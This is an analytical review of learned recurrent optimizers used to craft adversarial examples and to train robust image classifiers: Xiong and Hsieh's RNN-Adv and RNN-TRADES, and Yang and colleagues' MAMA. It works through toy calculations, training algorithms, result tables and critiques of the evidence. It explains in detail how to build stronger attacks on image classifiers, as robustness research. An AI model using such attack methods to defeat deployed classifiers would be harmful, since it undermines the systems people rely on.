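An optimizer with one hidden unit can be run by hand. Let U = 0.5, V = 0.3 and W = 0, so that it has no memory. At d = 0 the slope is 1, the hidden state is tanh(0.5) = 0.462, and the update is tanh(0.3 × 0.462) = 0.138. At d = 0.138 the slope has fallen to 0.173, which gives a hidden state of 0.087 and an update of 0.026. The first three updates bring d to 0.138, 0.164 and 0.166, close to the maximum at d = 1/6.

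The optimizer works so well here because its weights suit this loss. For small inputs, tanh(z) is close to z, so the update is about UV = 0.15 times the slope. A step of one sixth of the slope would cover the remaining distance exactly, so each step covers about 90% of it. The four halving steps in the earlier comparison did equally well only because their schedule happened to fit.

With W = 0.5, the first step is the same because there is no earlier hidden state to carry over. At the second step, the optimizer adds half of the old hidden state, which comes to 0.231, to the current slope's contribution of 0.087. The update is 0.092 instead of 0.026, and the search overshoots to 0.230. It then oscillates around the maximum with shrinking amplitude.

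In this small-input approximation, the rule is

δₜ ≈ UV · gₜ + W · δₜ₋₁

This is classical momentum, in which each update adds a fraction W of the previous one. With ten hidden units, the network can also learn more complex kinds of memory. W is then a matrix, and the weight on the gradient from k steps earlier is roughly V Wᵏ U, so the influence of old gradients can fade at several speeds or even change sign.

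Momentum hurts on this loss because the optimizer already had a good step length, but it helps when the steps are too short. The table repeats both runs with U = 0.1 and adds a run with a bias. V is 0.3 in every run.

| U | W | Output bias | First three points | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | 0.138, 0.164, 0.166 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.138, 0.230, 0.219 | 0.164 |
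| 0.1 | 0 | None | 0.030, 0.054, 0.075 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | None | 0.030, 0.069, 0.106 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.186, 0.219, 0.222 | 0.223 |

With U = 0.1, the search is still 0.023 short of the maximum after ten steps without memory, but ends 0.006 past it with memory. A real attack may involve both situations at once, because the loss curves more sharply for some images and pixels than for others, while all share the same weights. Memory could then compensate where the shared step length is too short, but may cause overshooting elsewhere.

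*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) found another use for the hidden state in recurrent optimizers trained on ordinary optimization problems. Large gradients push the state toward the flat ends of an S-shaped curve, where further input changes the output less, so the effective learning rate falls. It rises again when the gradients shrink. Ordinary momentum has a fixed learning rate, which must be low enough to keep the optimization stable when an occasional gradient is large. Xiong and Hsieh's network has the S-shaped tanh that this mechanism requires, but whether the network learns to use the mechanism in attacks is an open question.

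### Removing the biases

Neural networks usually have biases, constants that they add whatever the input. With biases, the optimizer would be

hₜ₊₁ = tanh( U gₜ + W hₜ + b₂ )

δₜ = tanh( V hₜ + b₁ )

Xiong and Hsieh removed both bias terms. Near a maximum the gradient is close to zero, and a good optimizer should stay where it is. But if the gradient and the hidden state were both zero, an output bias b₁ would still produce an update of tanh(b₁) and push the image away from the maximum.

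In the toy problem, an output bias of 0.05 moves the resting point from 0.167 to 0.223. The search stops there because the slope is negative enough to cancel the bias. The loss there is 0.074, compared with 0.083 at the maximum.

In principle the network could learn that the best bias is zero, but Xiong and Hsieh thought this unlikely with so few steps. The toy problem supports them. After one step, the loss is 0.082 with the bias and 0.081 without it, because the bias happened to push in the right direction. The bias does harm only later, so training on just a few steps may favour a bias that would be harmful in a longer attack.

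Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, later gave a related argument a theoretical basis. They considered smooth convex losses, which an optimizer tries to minimize, and asked two things of an update rule: that it converge to a minimum from any starting point, and that its update at a minimum tend to zero as the steps continue. Under these conditions, and if the rule doesn't react too abruptly to its inputs, the update at step k must have the form

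Pₖ∇f(xₖ) + bₖ

where Pₖ is a bounded matrix and bₖ tends to zero. A network with a constant output bias violates the condition at the minimum, unless the rest of the network happens to cancel the bias.

The term bₖ contains every part of the update that isn't a multiple of the current gradient, including momentum as well as the network's bias weights. Memory is therefore compatible with the theorem as long as its influence fades, as it does in the toy problem with W = 0.5. But the theorem concerns convex losses and what happens after infinitely many steps, so it doesn't establish whether a bias would hurt a ten-step attack on a neural network.

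The budget also limits how often the bias argument applies. Many pixels in a real attack end at the edge of their allowed range, where the gradient still points outward. A bias has no effect there unless it outweighs the gradient. PGD itself would fail the test at an interior maximum, because its steps don't shrink as the gradient does. Under Xiong and Hsieh's convention that the sign of zero is 1, it would step away from an exact maximum.

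Wherever the pixel ends up, removing the biases also keeps the optimizer from having a built-in preference for making pixels brighter or darker, because reversing the sign of every gradient then reverses every update. An output bias would push all pixels in the same direction, whatever the image. A bias of 0.05 would exceed the CIFAR-10 budget in one step if nothing opposed it.

### A training objective for all ten steps

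The optimizer's goal is a high loss after the last step, but Xiong and Hsieh trained it on the loss after every step:

L(φ) = Σ wₜ · L(θ, x′ₜ, y), with wₜ = t, for t = 1 to 10

The weights add up to 55, so the final loss gets 10/55, or 18%, of the total weight, and the loss after the first step gets less than 2%. Andrychowicz and colleagues had weighted all steps equally. Xiong and Hsieh report that including the intermediate steps improved performance and made the optimizer raise the loss sooner, but they give no figures for this comparison.

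Both researchers had used the same increasing weights before. In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent optimizer to attack classifiers whose gradients are hidden. It was also coordinate-wise with ten hidden units, but it used an LSTM. They chose the weights so that training would emphasize the final loss over quick early progress.

Memory had a more obvious purpose for Ruan and colleagues, who could only estimate gradients by testing random changes to the image. These estimates were very noisy, and a recurrent network can reduce the noise by combining several of them. In white-box adversarial training, the gradients are normally exact, so the hidden state can help only by tracking how the gradient changes from step to step.

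### The algorithm

Classifier and optimizer train together. The training algorithm starts with random weights for both networks, or with pretrained ones, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. For each image, set the hidden state and the two running totals, L_φ for the optimizer and L_θ for the classifier, to zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image.
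4. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the current image.
5. Run the recurrent network on every pixel value to get the updates and the new hidden states.
6. Add the updates to the image and clip it to the perturbation budget.
7. Compute the loss at the new image, multiply it by the number of the step, and add it to L_φ.
8. After ten rounds of steps 4 to 7, add the loss at the final image to L_θ.
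9. When the whole batch is done, change φ to raise the average L_φ, and change θ to lower the average L_θ.

(As printed, the totals return to zero for each image, which would erase the images before it. The division by the batch size at the end shows that Xiong and Hsieh meant an average over the batch.)

The starting noise is only about a thirtieth of the CIFAR-10 budget, so the attack begins almost at the clean image, whereas Mądry and colleagues' PGD starts anywhere in the allowed box. Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer is therefore nearly deterministic, and any benefit must come from better steps rather than from the variety that Jang and colleagues wanted.

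In theory, the classifier trains against an optimizer with the best possible weights φ*. In practice, φ gets one update per batch, so it lags behind the classifier, as earlier generators did. The lag should do less harm here because the optimizer takes the current gradient as input, which reduced the same problem for the Grad attacker. The optimizer also has very few weights and plenty of data to fit them, since the cell runs about three million times on a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Convolutional generators reuse their weights across an image too, but they have thousands of times as many.

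The same algorithm works with TRADES. The optimizer takes the gradient of the TRADES stability penalty as input and learns to raise that penalty instead of the ordinary loss. The initial noise is essential here because the penalty's gradient is zero at the clean image, and a recurrent network without biases that starts from a zero hidden state would never perturb the image.

Training the optimizer need not add many passes through the classifier. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided second derivatives by ignoring, during backpropagation, how each gradient depends on earlier steps. With this simplification, updating φ requires only the gradients at the ten perturbed images. The attack already computes nine of these for its next steps, and the classifier's own training pass can supply the last. Xiong and Hsieh don't say whether they made this simplification, and an implementation that recomputes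 these gradients would be considerably slower.

### Why ten steps are manageable

The toy problem also shows how exploding gradients depend on the number of steps. Without memory, each step near the maximum multiplies a small earlier change by 1 − 6UV, or 0.1 for the weights used earlier, so the change soon disappears. With UV = 0.4, the factor would be −1.4, so ten steps would enlarge the change about 29 times, and a hundred steps about 4 × 10¹⁴ times, if neither tanh nor the clip limited it.

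Xiong and Hsieh report that they didn't encounter exploding gradients because they needed only about ten steps. If they also ignored second derivatives, the risk is even smaller, because the factor for the pixel itself is then exactly 1 and only the hidden state's weights W can make the signal grow.

Experiments on other optimizers also suggest that short runs are easier to learn from. Metz and colleagues varied the momentum of an optimizer on a loss with two valleys. With low momentum it stopped in the nearer valley, with more it reached the deeper one, and with still more it swung between them before settling. The loss after a few steps varied smoothly with the momentum, but after many steps it changed almost abruptly at some values, where a tiny change in momentum led the optimizer to a different valley and the gradient with respect to momentum became enormous.

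In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for a learned optimizer that trained a small MNIST network. The loss was a smooth function of the optimizer's weights after a few steps and became rough in places after more steps. Even ten steps can be too many, though. In a simulated robot task, the loss was rough after only eight steps, and averaging over random runs made it much smoother.

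Unlike ordinary training, an attack must also keep each pixel within a budget, which it enforces by clipping. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, pointed out that the clip can make gradients vanish. If an update would take a pixel beyond its budget, the clip returns it to the edge, where a slightly larger or smaller update would also have ended. The gradient through the clip is therefore zero for that pixel, and the losses at later steps provide no signal about how far the update should have gone. Yang and colleagues avoided this by computing the backward pass as if the clip had changed nothing.

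Xiong and Hsieh describe no such correction, although their optimizer can reach the edge of the budget in a single step. This may be another reason their intermediate losses helped. If a pixel reaches the edge at the fourth step, the losses after the first three steps can still train the optimizer to improve those steps.

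## What the recurrent optimizer achieved in training

Xiong and Hsieh used their optimizer in place of PGD in ordinary adversarial training (which they call RNN-Adv) and in TRADES (RNN-TRADES). They also used it to attack trained classifiers. It beat ten-step PGD both in training and as an attack, usually by one or two percentage points, but training with it took about twice as long.

### The experiments

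Xiong and Hsieh used a classifier with four convolutional layers on MNIST, and VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were the usual 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and every training method took ten inner steps. The baselines were PGD training, TRADES and L2LDA, all run from public code with the recommended settings. They trained with each method five times, using different random seeds, and reported the lowest accuracy.

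The finished classifiers were tested with five white-box attacks: PGD with 10 steps, PGD with 100 steps, CW with 100 steps, L2LDA's generator with 10 steps, and RNN-Adv's optimizer with 10 steps. Both PGD attacks used a step size of ε/4. A classifier's worst score is its lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks.

This score slightly overstates robustness. If one image withstands PGD but not CW, and another withstands CW but not PGD, each attack succeeds on only one image, but an attacker who tried both attacks would succeed on both images. A stricter test counts an image as robust only if it withstands every attack. AutoAttack, published in the same year, works this way, but Xiong and Hsieh did not run it.

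The CW results on MNIST are also a weak test of the defended networks, because CW mostly failed even against the undefended one. It left that network with 83.63% accuracy, while 100-step PGD left it with 0.42%.

### Robust accuracy

Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the worst score, in percent.

| Trained with | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.46 / 0.42 | 93.66 / 0.08 | 95.14 / 0.00 |
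| PGD | 99.17 / 94.28 | 81.11 / 40.75 | 86.28 / 45.13 |
| RNN-Adv | 99.20 / 95.51 | 81.22 / 42.89 | 85.92 / 45.98 |
| TRADES | 99.52 / 95.50 | 78.08 / 45.94 | 85.89 / 52.68 |
| RNN-TRADES | 99.46 / 95.80 | 80.76 / 47.23 | 84.21 / 54.11 |
| L2LDA | 98.76 / 93.16 | 77.47 / 34.27 | 85.30 / 44.19 |

The learned optimizer raised the worst score in all six comparisons with PGD, by 0.30 to 2.14 points. It also raised accuracy under each of the five attacks. If the choice of optimizer made no difference, all six comparisons would favour the learned optimizer only about one time in 64, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to luck.

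The size of each gain is less certain. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 0.85-point gain on the Wide ResNet is 85 images. Reporting the lowest of five runs also favors the more consistent method, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. If PGD training had a standard deviation of one point between runs and RNN-Adv didn't vary at all, RNN-Adv would appear about 1.2 points better even if the two had the same mean. Xiong and Hsieh give no standard deviations, so readers can't easily tell how much of the gain comes from consistency.

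The training objective mattered more than the optimizer. Switching from the min-max objective to TRADES while keeping PGD gained 5.2 points on VGG-16 and 7.6 on the Wide ResNet. TRADES with PGD was clearly more robust than RNN-Adv on both networks and practically tied with it on MNIST.

### A gain that could be a trade-off

On the Wide ResNet, RNN-TRADES gained 1.43 points in the worst score but lost 1.68 points on clean images. TRADES can also trade clean accuracy for robustness without a new optimizer, by changing λ. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 1 to 6, their network lost 3.7 points on clean images and gained 7.5 under attack, or about two points gained for each point lost. At that rate, a loss of 1.68 points on clean images should bring a gain of more than three points under attack.

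A stronger inner search could have a similar effect to a smaller λ. It finds perturbed images whose outputs differ more from the clean output, which increases the stability penalty relative to the clean loss. Ruling this out would require training TRADES with several values of λ and comparing the two optimizers at equal clean accuracy.

The gain also looks smaller next to the published results for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues' network classified 84.92% of clean images correctly and 56.61% under a twenty-step attack. The RNN-TRADES network classified 84.21% of clean images correctly and 56.35% under ten-step PGD. The networks and attack settings may differ, and the RNN-TRADES figures are the lowest of five runs, but the results don't show an improvement over the best ordinary TRADES training.

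The gain on the Wide ResNet also depends on the attack. RNN-TRADES is 3.00 points ahead of TRADES under 100-step PGD but only 0.43 points ahead under CW. The 1.43-point gain compares TRADES under PGD, its worst attack, with RNN-TRADES under CW. A defence that improves much more against one loss than another may have some gradient masking, although the difference here is small compared with the ten-point drops in some of Jiang and colleagues' networks.

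The VGG-16 results are better evidence for the optimizer. On that network, RNN-TRADES improved clean accuracy by 2.68 points and the worst score by 1.29, whereas changing λ would normally improve one and lower the other. The lead of RNN-TRADES over TRADES was about the same under PGD and CW. RNN-Adv also gained 2.14 points on VGG-16 without losing clean accuracy.

### A larger set of photographs

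Xiong and Hsieh also tried Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained on clean images for two epochs with each method, using a budget of 0.005. They then tested it at 0.025, five times the training budget.

Under 100-step PGD, the strongest attack, accuracy was 4.88% for the classifier trained with PGD and 6.04% for RNN-Adv, and 4.80% for TRADES and 5.79% for RNN-TRADES. These differences of about one point are smaller than the two to three points that Xiong and Hsieh say their models always gain. All four classifiers also did worse than random guessing among nine equally common classes, which would be right 11% of the time. The results point in the same direction as those on CIFAR-10, but they provide little evidence that the method works on larger images. A test at the budget used in training would have been more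 informative.

### The optimizer as an attack

The optimizer from RNN-Adv training could also attack classifiers trained by other methods. The table shows VGG-16's percentage accuracy under each attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Classifier trained with | L2LDA, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps | Learned optimizer, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Learned optimizer, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
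| PGD | 43.55 | 42.32 | 41.07 | 40.75 | 40.70 |
| TRADES | 49.94 | 48.83 | 48.38 | 48.30 | 48.27 |
| L2LDA | 36.27 | 35.49 | 34.54 | 34.27 | 34.19 |
| RNN-Adv | 46.20 | 44.98 | 43.21 | 42.89 | 42.89 |
| RNN-TRADES | 51.29 | 50.23 | 49.49 | 49.42 | 49.28 |

With 10 steps, the learned optimizer achieved most of what PGD gained from 90 extra steps. Against the PGD-trained classifier, going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy by 1.57 points, and replacing the 10 PGD steps with 10 learned steps lowered it by 1.25 points, or 80% as much. Across the five classifiers, this share was between 78% and 91%.

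The optimizer trained only on ten-step attacks but remained useful over forty steps, even though learned optimizers often fail when run for longer than they were in training. It also worked on classifiers it had not trained with, because it takes each new classifier's gradients as input.

With 40 steps, the optimizer matched 100-step PGD or beat it by at most 0.14 points. This fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about the limits of gradient attacks. The learned optimizer seems to match PGD in fewer steps, without finding many adversarial examples that PGD would miss. On MNIST, 10 learned steps were stronger than 100 PGD steps against three of the five defended classifiers, but by no more than 0.11 points.

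Changing the attack's loss sometimes helped more than changing its optimizer. Against the TRADES-trained VGG-16, CW left 45.94% accuracy, 2.3 points less than the learned optimizer left with forty steps. The learned optimizer had been trained to raise the ordinary training loss, which was less effective here than CW's loss.

### Why the loss rises faster at first

Xiong and Hsieh recorded the loss after each of the ten steps for PGD, L2LDA's generator and their own learned optimizer, on four of the VGG-16 classifiers. Their optimizer produced the highest loss throughout, with its largest lead in the first few steps. It also reduced accuracy fastest and furthest. Xiong and Hsieh take this as a sign that a learned optimizer can converge faster than a hand-written one.

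Step size may explain a good part of the learned optimizer's early lead over PGD. With steps of ε/4, PGD needs four steps to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, while the learned optimizer can do so in a single update. FGSM also makes the whole move in one step, so it too could be ahead of PGD after the first step, especially where the loss is nearly linear.

The training objective also encouraged a fast start because it included the loss after every step, while PGD's step size was a compromise meant to work over the whole attack. A fairer baseline would be PGD with large steps at first and smaller ones later, like the halving steps in the toy problem.

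### Transfer attacks and loss surfaces

If a classifier's robustness comes from gradient masking, adversarial examples made on another network may fool it more often than those made with its own gradients. Xiong and Hsieh therefore trained two substitute VGG-16 networks, one on clean images and one with ten-step PGD, and used both to make adversarial examples for the defended classifiers.

| Classifier trained with | Clean images | Examples from the undefended substitute | Examples from the PGD-trained substitute |
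|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.11% | 79.94% | 62.57% |
| RNN-Adv | 81.22% | 80.58% | 63.17% |
| TRADES | 78.08% | 77.01% | 65.41% |
| RNN-TRADES | 80.76% | 79.54% | 67.09% |
| L2LDA | 77.47% | 76.37% | 60.32% |

Transfer attacks were much weaker than white-box attacks on every classifier, so this test shows no sign of masking. However, it can detect only severe masking, because milder masking could weaken white-box attacks and still leave them much stronger than transfer attacks.

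Xiong and Hsieh also see their classifiers' higher scores as evidence of great resistance to transfer attacks. But examples from the undefended substitute lowered accuracy by only about one point or less, so those scores mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy. With the PGD-trained substitute, RNN-TRADES is 1.68 points ahead of TRADES, but it was 2.68 points ahead on clean images, so the attack lowered its accuracy by one point more.

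Xiong and Hsieh plotted the loss around an input along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of +1s and −1s. The surface was smoother for the VGG-16 networks trained with the learned optimizer. Its highest point was about 7.61 with PGD training and 3.66 with RNN-Adv.

A smooth surface is mildly reassuring, because a jagged one can make gradient attacks less effective. But the plots cover only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a classifier with a lower loss can still be wrong. If the plots show the cross-entropy loss for a single image, a loss of 7.61 means that the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.05%, and a loss of 3.66 means 2.6%. With ten classes, the most probable class must have at least 10%, so each classifier would be wrong at the highest-loss point on its plot, though the one trained with RNN-Adv would be less confident in its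 wrong answer.

### The cost of training

Training with the 120-weight optimizer took much less time than with L2LDA's generator, which has 500,944 weights, but more than with PGD. These are the times for one epoch with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10:

| Trained with | Seconds per epoch | Compared with PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 122.24 | 1.0 |
| RNN-Adv | 268.50 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 189.43 | 1.5 |
| RNN-TRADES | 443.52 | 3.6 |
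| L2LDA | 1,972.41 | 16.1 |

Xiong and Hsieh consider the extra time acceptable in return for better robustness. Their aim differed from that of Jiang and colleagues, whose convolutional attackers took 47% to 61% as long as PGD training because they needed only one or two gradients. The recurrent optimizer needs as many gradients as ten-step PGD, so it can't save time unless it runs for fewer steps. Its strong start makes this an obvious experiment, but Xiong and Hsieh report no training with four or five learned steps.

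Training time probably doubled because the optimizer's 120 weights have to be learned. Running the optimizer adds little, since it takes only a small fraction of the multiplications in a VGG-16 pass. PGD training needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the classifier per batch, ten for the attack and one to update the classifier. If the program computes the loss separately after each learned step and then backpropagates from all ten losses, it needs about twenty-one passes. That would take 1.9 times as long, close to the measured 2.2. Reusing the gradients from the attack would avoid most of the extra passes.

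Both methods take ten steps in this comparison, but the learned optimizer takes more than twice as long. At the same time per step, PGD training could run about 23 steps in the 268.5 seconds that RNN-Adv takes. This might be enough to match RNN-Adv, but Xiong and Hsieh report no such run.

### Does memory explain the gains?

Xiong and Hsieh proposed a recurrent network because it can use information from earlier steps, and they regard its lead over L2LDA as a success for this design. On VGG-16, RNN-Adv beat L2LDA by 8.62 points in the worst score. But L2LDA's generator is about 4,200 times as large, takes the whole image and random noise as input, and has no hidden state. Any of these differences could have contributed to RNN-Adv's lead.

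The two systems were also designed for different goals, and the generator of Jang and colleagues gives up some attack strength for variety. It was a weaker attack than ten-step PGD on every classifier in these experiments. It would therefore be surprising if training with it had produced a more robust classifier than training with PGD did, unless the variety made up for the weaker attack.

The settings may have put L2LDA at a further disadvantage. In their public code, *l2l da*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) recommend CIFAR-10 settings, including the weight on variety, for a small pretrained ResNet-20, not for VGG-16 or a Wide ResNet. They also warn users to check the configuration before changing anything. L2LDA trailed RNN-Adv by 8.62 points on VGG-16 but by only 1.79 on the Wide ResNet. Such a large difference between two classifiers on the same dataset looks more like a tuning problem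 than a general weakness of convolutional generators.

Xiong and Hsieh ran neither Grad L2L nor 2-Step L2L, the convolutional attackers most worth comparing with RNN-Adv. They chose L2LDA because they considered it the best of the earlier learned methods, but the published numbers don't support that choice. The Wide ResNet that Jiang and colleagues trained with 2-Step L2L scored 52.12% under 100-step PGD, about six points higher than the one trained with RNN-Adv. The two groups trained and tested differently, so this doesn't prove that the convolutional attacker is better, but it does make the omission more serious.

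This may have had a practical reason, since in March 2020 Jiang and colleagues still planned to release their code only after a journal or conference accepted the paper. They have since published the training scripts for both CIFAR-10 attackers, so anyone could now run the comparison.

Their results also show that an attacker can be strong with very little recurrence. The 2-Step attacker used only two gradients to reduce the accuracy of the classifier it trained with to 52.71%, compared with 54.32% for 20-step PGD and 52.12% for 100-step PGD. It has no memory, but it can use neighbouring pixels, which may serve the same purpose as memory is meant to serve in the recurrent optimizer. It might be less effective against other classifiers, since its weights hold more information about the one it trained with.

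PGD is in some ways a better comparison than L2LDA for judging the effect of memory. Like the recurrent optimizer, it treats every pixel separately, takes only the current gradient as input at each step and runs for ten steps. But the recurrent optimizer also sets its own step lengths and can respond to the size of the gradient, so its gain over PGD need not come from memory either. Better step sizes alone helped in Xiong and Hsieh's MNIST experiment with line search, which uses no earlier gradients. Training with line search removed 11% of the errors under PGD, while RNN-Adv removed 18% of the errors under ten-step PGD in the main MNIST experiment. The baselines were different, but the gains are close enough that step size could plausibly explain much of the improvement.

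To isolate memory, one would train an optimizer that differs from theirs only in having none. The simplest way is to set W, the weights that carry the old hidden state forward, to zero. This also removes 100 of the 120 weights, however, so the smaller network might do worse for lack of capacity. A better control uses those 100 weights as an ordinary second layer:

δₜ = tanh( V tanh( W tanh( U gₜ ) ) )

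This network again has 10 + 100 + 10 = 120 weights and takes the same gradient as input, but it carries no hidden state from one step to the next. If it matched RNN-Adv with the same training and number of steps (ten), the gain would come from learning a better response to the current gradient. If it did clearly worse, the hidden state would account for at least some of the gain.

Even then, the hidden state might help only by tracking how many steps have passed. In the toy problem with U = 0.1, W = 0.5 and V = 0.3, suppose that the slope stays at 1. The first three updates are 0.030, 0.045 and 0.052, because the hidden state builds up from zero. The optimizer is following a schedule of growing steps even though the gradient stays the same. A version of PGD with a separate learned step size for each of its ten steps could also follow a schedule, without storing any past gradients. Only an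 advantage over both this version and the memory-free network would be good evidence that the record of past gradients itself improves the attack.

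## Recurrent optimizers used as attacks in their own right

Xiong and Hsieh designed their optimizer for adversarial training and found that it also worked well as an attack on classifiers that were already trained. Other researchers have trained recurrent optimizers only to attack. The most ambitious of these is Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA), by Yang, Dong and colleagues, who wanted a more reliable test of robustness. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so an attack that lowers it by even a fraction of a point gives a more accurate estimate.

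An optimizer used only to attack has a fixed target, so it doesn't need to keep learning as it would if the classifier were changing. But it has to work on many defences, including some that appear only after its training has ended. The defences differ in architecture, training method and data, and Yang and colleagues argued that this variety makes it hard to write one good update rule by hand. Learned rules can struggle with variety too, as when Andrychowicz and colleagues' optimizer failed on ReLU networks.

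### An LSTM in place of the sign

MAMA's attack has the same overall form as PGD:

(gₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y), hₜ; φ)

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · gₜ )

PGD sets gₜ to the sign of the gradient. In MAMA, a two-layer LSTM m with weights φ outputs gₜ and carries a hidden state hₜ from step to step.

Xiong and Hsieh's network has no gates, so its weights W largely determine how quickly the influence of an old gradient fades. An LSTM is more flexible. Besides the hidden state it keeps a cell state c, which it updates by

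cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

Here c̃ₜ is new content computed from the current input and the hidden state, and the gates fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1. About 35% of an old value survives ten steps if fₜ stays at 0.9, but only about 0.1% survives if it stays at 0.5. The network recomputes the gates at every step, so it can learn to keep its record of past gradients while they point in similar directions and drop it after they reverse.

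Clipping causes zero gradients in training, so Yang and colleagues gave the clip a derivative of 1 in the backward pass, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Whether this helps depends on the slope of the loss at the edge of the budget. If the loss still rises outward, the estimator pushes the optimizer toward a larger update, which changes nothing because the clip removes the excess. If the loss rises back toward the original pixel value, the estimator pushes toward a smaller update, a correction that the true derivative of zero could not start. After enough training, the pixel stops short of the edge, at a point where the loss is higher.

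### A penalty for leaving PGD's direction

An optimizer with random initial weights starts out much worse than PGD. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps its updates close to PGD's direction, so the optimizer only has to learn where to depart from PGD.

The penalty follows from a Gaussian prior. Let s be the sign of the gradient, and suppose that, before looking at the loss any further, we expect a good update g to lie near s, with a spread of σ at every pixel:

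p(g) ∝ exp( −‖g − s‖² / 2σ² )

Now weight each candidate by exp(L), where L is the loss after the update. For cross-entropy this is 1 divided by the probability of the true class, so an update counts for more the less the classifier believes in the right answer. Multiplying the two factors and taking the logarithm gives

L(θ, x + αg, y) − ‖g − s‖² / 2σ² + constant

The best update under this criterion has a high loss and a small distance from PGD's direction. The sign in front of the distance has to be negative, because a plus would reward the optimizer for moving away from PGD. The derivation in the appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper has a wrong sign. Since exp(L) isn't a proper probability, the argument is best taken as motivation for the penalty, not as proof that it is the right one.

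The penalty interferes more with the direction of an update than with its length. PGD's direction is +1 or −1 at each pixel. Reversing it at one pixel adds 4 to the squared distance, as much as shortening the step by 10% at 400 pixels.

On the one-pixel loss d − 3d² from the toy problem, the penalty's influence can be worked out exactly. Let the search be at d = 0.1 with α = 0.1. PGD takes a full step to 0.2 and passes the maximum at d = 1/6. The best choice would be g = 0.67. With the penalty, and writing λ for 1/σ², the best choice becomes

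g = (0.04 + λ) / (0.06 + λ)

At λ = 0.06 this is 0.83, which moves the search to 0.183, where the loss is 0.0825. PGD's full step gives a loss of 0.08, and the maximum is 0.0833. A very large λ would turn the optimizer back into PGD, and it would overshoot as PGD does. A strong penalty therefore makes training safer but reduces the possible improvement from it.

### Preparing for unfamiliar defences

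An optimizer trained on several defences at once may still fail against a new one, because it might learn a rule that exploits some peculiarity of the defences in the training set. MAMA simulates encountering a new defence during training. In each round, it splits the defences into a meta-train group and a meta-test group. It makes a trial update to the optimizer's weights using the meta-train group, then measures how well the updated optimizer attacks the meta-test group.

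If A₁ and A₂ are the training objectives on the two groups, the procedure is, in outline,

φ′ = φ + β∇A₁(φ)

max over φ of A₁(φ) + A₂(φ′)

where β is the size of the trial update. For small β, the second term is approximately

A₂(φ) + β ∇A₁(φ) · ∇A₂(φ)

The product of the two gradients is positive if a change in φ that strengthens the attack on one group also strengthens it on the other, and negative if the change weakens the attack on the other. Ordinary training on all defences together would maximize only A₁ + A₂, so it could improve the attack on some defences while weakening it on others. The extra product favours weights at which the two groups' gradients point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues call the simpler version without this split BMA.

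The approach still depends on which defences are available. If they are all variants of adversarial training, the meta-test group will resemble the meta-train group, so the split can't prepare the optimizer for a defence that works differently.

### A fairer test against a convolutional network

Yang and colleagues also trained a convolutional attacker, Adv-CNN, for comparison. It takes gradients as input and runs repeatedly, so it avoids the two weaknesses that made many earlier convolutional generators easy to beat. On HYDRA, a defence that combines adversarial training with removing many of the network's connections, accuracy was 58.73% under PGD, 59.42% under Adv-CNN and 58.57% under the LSTM.

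The convolutional attacker was 0.69 points weaker than PGD, the hand-written rule it was meant to improve on, while the LSTM was 0.16 points stronger, or 16 images out of 10,000. This supports Xiong and Hsieh's view that a small recurrent network is a better choice than a large convolutional one. The comparison is also more informative than their own comparison with L2LDA, because L2LDA's generator gives up some attack strength for variety.

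The comparison between the LSTM and Adv-CNN doesn't establish whether memory explains the LSTM's advantage. The two attackers also differ in architecture, and a convolutional network is harder to train into a good imitation of PGD's pixel-by-pixel rule. PGD, which has no memory, came much closer to the LSTM's performance than Adv-CNN did. Convolutional attackers don't always lose to PGD, since Jiang and colleagues' 2-Step attacker was stronger than 20-step PGD against the classifier it trained with.

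### MAMA against AutoAttack

A harder test compared the full system with AutoAttack on twelve defences. MAMA's margins were mostly between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a point, and it needed about a quarter as many forward passes. On CIFAR-10, a margin of 0.05 points is five test images. The survey *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) describes the result as comparable effectiveness with less computation, which seems about right.

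Even the small margins are useful in a robustness test. Anyone can check that an adversarial example stays within the budget and fools the classifier, so a lower robustness score is a valid correction however the attack found its examples. But the margins are weak evidence about the quality of the learned update rule. AutoAttack combines several attacks with different losses, so a comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. The comparison with PGD on HYDRA is more direct, and the difference there is only 0.16 points.

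Other work suggests that a better update rule would do little to improve white-box attacks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) compares PGD with Auto-PGD, a hand-written version with adaptive step sizes and momentum, and reports that Auto-PGD often performs about the same as or worse than fixed-step PGD. It also notes that attacks that don't use the gradient's sign usually perform comparably given enough iterations. This is to be expected if Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks is right.

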